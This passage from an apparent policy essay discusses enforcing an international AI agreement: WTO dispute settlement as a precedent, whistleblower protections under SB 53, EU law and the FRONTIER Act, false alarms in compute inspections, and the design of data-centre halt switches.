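Recourse between governments is harder because no court can send officers to enforce its judgment. Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of threats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system was meant to produce results that differed from what the balance of power would dictate, and often did from 1995 to 2019.

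At the WTO, a government that thought another had broken trade rules first asked for talks. If the talks didn't settle the dispute within 60 days, it could take the case to a panel, usually of three experts. Either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. A ruling took effect unless every WTO government, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the loser couldn't block it alone. If the loser didn't comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

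Powerful members did sometimes give way. In 2003 the United States dropped its tariffs on steel after losing an appeal, with the European Union ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. A case closer to compute concerned China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics. The United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012. China lost in 2014 and ended its export quotas at the start of 2015.

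Small countries could win too, but they had trouble getting larger ones to comply. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. Two years later, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, including protection for American copyrights and patents. The United States kept most of the restrictions. Under an AI agreement, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but Barbados would have nothing comparable. The WTO also generally aims to end a violation and doesn't compensate anyone for past losses. That would be a serious defect in an AI agreement if a developer can lose its place in the market after a few months' delay.

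One member was able to disable the World Trade Organization's appeals system because governments appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States refused every appointment, complaining, among other things, that the judges exceeded their authority and missed deadlines. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the ruling without effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the appeal.

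In January 2023, the United States appealed WTO panel rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had defended on national-security grounds. The appeal blocked the rulings because the WTO's appeals body had no members to hear it. A group including the EU and China has created a substitute appeals system, but the United States hasn't joined. China also filed a complaint against American chip export controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and no panel had ruled on the complaint by 2025.

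An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive, or by filling vacancies by lot from a list that members approved in advance. It could also make a panel's ruling final whenever the appeals body can't sit. The national-security defence is harder to address, since governments could describe almost any decision about frontier AI as a matter of national security. A treaty could let judges examine whether the claim was made in good faith, but a powerful country that rejected their ruling could still leave the treaty.

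### Protection for people who report violations

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, as Ticong (2025) noted in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* before the bill passed. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company then has a heavy burden of proof.

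These rules leave out some of the people most likely to notice hidden compute. A technician at a cloud company might see chips running a job that the developer never declared, but SB 53's special protections wouldn't cover her. Those protections also don't cover conversations with an outside assessor such as METR, which were the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. Other laws might help in particular cases, but an employee would need a lawyer to tell her whether they apply.

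EU law covers more people, protecting contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Its whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. An authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the person may go public and still be protected. This gives people recourse when a report is ignored, although three months is a long time to wait if the violation is a training run.

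A June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contained whistleblower protections, but its sponsors left them out of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft, criticised as the weaker bill, does include some. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would let any employee send a report to the government but wouldn't protect that employee's job afterwards. It also wouldn't require the Secretary to act on the report. Only licensed verifiers at the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

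Victims of a disaster would have little recourse against a verifier that missed the warning signs. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

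An engineer who exposes a secret government project can't expect much help from her own country's courts. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. An international inspectorate would probably have to offer some whistleblowers a safe way to leave the country.

### Acting on a doubtful finding

Even a good test produces many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, of which 10 are hiding a training run. Their test catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sites. They would get 9 or 10 genuine alarms and about 20 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be right. If they added a second test that was equally accurate and independent of the first, about 96% of the sites that failed both would be cheating. Repeating the reading with the same faulty meter wouldn't help, because the second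 reading wouldn't be independent of the first.

A treaty should require more than one kind of evidence before any lasting penalty, for instance a power record and a failed attempt to re-run the declared work. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control studies that recommend a permanent commission where experts from each side can clear up ambiguities. If the commission can't resolve them, inspectors can sample more jobs or interview more staff at the suspicious site. The developer's own employees, who may already have access to confidential records, can review them first, and outsiders can step in only if doubts remain.

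Some rules also have to protect the inspectors. A developer could commit many small violations, each too doubtful to punish, that add up to a big one. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage this. A treaty can also make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding records that would show whether it broke the rules.

### A halt switch used on a wrong finding

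The hypothetical site with 100,000 chips had a million chip-days that its developer hadn't declared. Suppose the chips were idle, but a faulty power meter recorded them as busy, and the officials in charge conclude that the developer is hiding a training run and use the halt switch. At $2 per chip-hour, the site loses $4.8 million of computing a day, or $144 million in 30 days, and the hospital loses its service.

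How likely this is depends on who must approve the halt. A bill introduced in July would let one department, Homeland Security, order the shutdown of AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A halt could instead require approval from three of five key-holders, which might take three days. In the table, each key-holder who examines a false finding accepts it one time in five, and an appeal takes 30 days.

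| Design | Delay before a justified halt | Chance that a false finding causes a halt | Average loss per false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key-holder, then an appeal | None | 20% | $28.8 million |
| Three of five must approve, then an appeal | 3 days | 6% | $8.3 million |
| One key-holder can halt for 3 days, and three of five must approve any extension | None | 20% | $4.4 million |

Requiring several approvals first saves about $20 million per false finding compared with letting one key-holder act and hearing an appeal later. But if the finding is right, the violation continues for three more days. If half of all findings are right, the delay is worth it as long as a real violation does less than about $7 million of harm a day. A model with a 1% daily chance of causing $1 billion in damage would exceed that limit, because its expected harm is $10 million a day. A training run that won't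 produce a dangerous model for months would usually fall well below it.

These savings depend on the key-holders judging independently, so at least some of them should have their own experts and evidence from a different instrument.

Emergency action makes most sense when waiting would make the harm irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has released them, and a cyberattack can spread around the world within hours. But the owner of a halted data centre can usually restart a training run from the last saved copy. So there is a good case for letting one key-holder halt a data centre immediately, with an independent review afterwards, provided the halt is short and ends automatically.

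Time limits alone aren't enough, because an official could keep issuing new three-day halts. The FRONTIER Act sensibly forbids a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. It would also allow a partial halt. At the imaginary site, officials could stop the training chips but keep the chips that serve customers running, so the hospital would keep its service while the experts argued about the meter.

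The owner should still get paid for the lost days if the review finds a mistake. A common fund would be a better source of compensation than the key-holder's own budget, because a key-holder that had to pay might hesitate in a real emergency. Publishing an account of each error would help discourage carelessness. For slower dangers, where three days make little difference, several key-holders should approve the halt first. Several should also approve any destruction of data centres under Plan A, even in an emergency, because a successful appeal can't restore destroyed chips.
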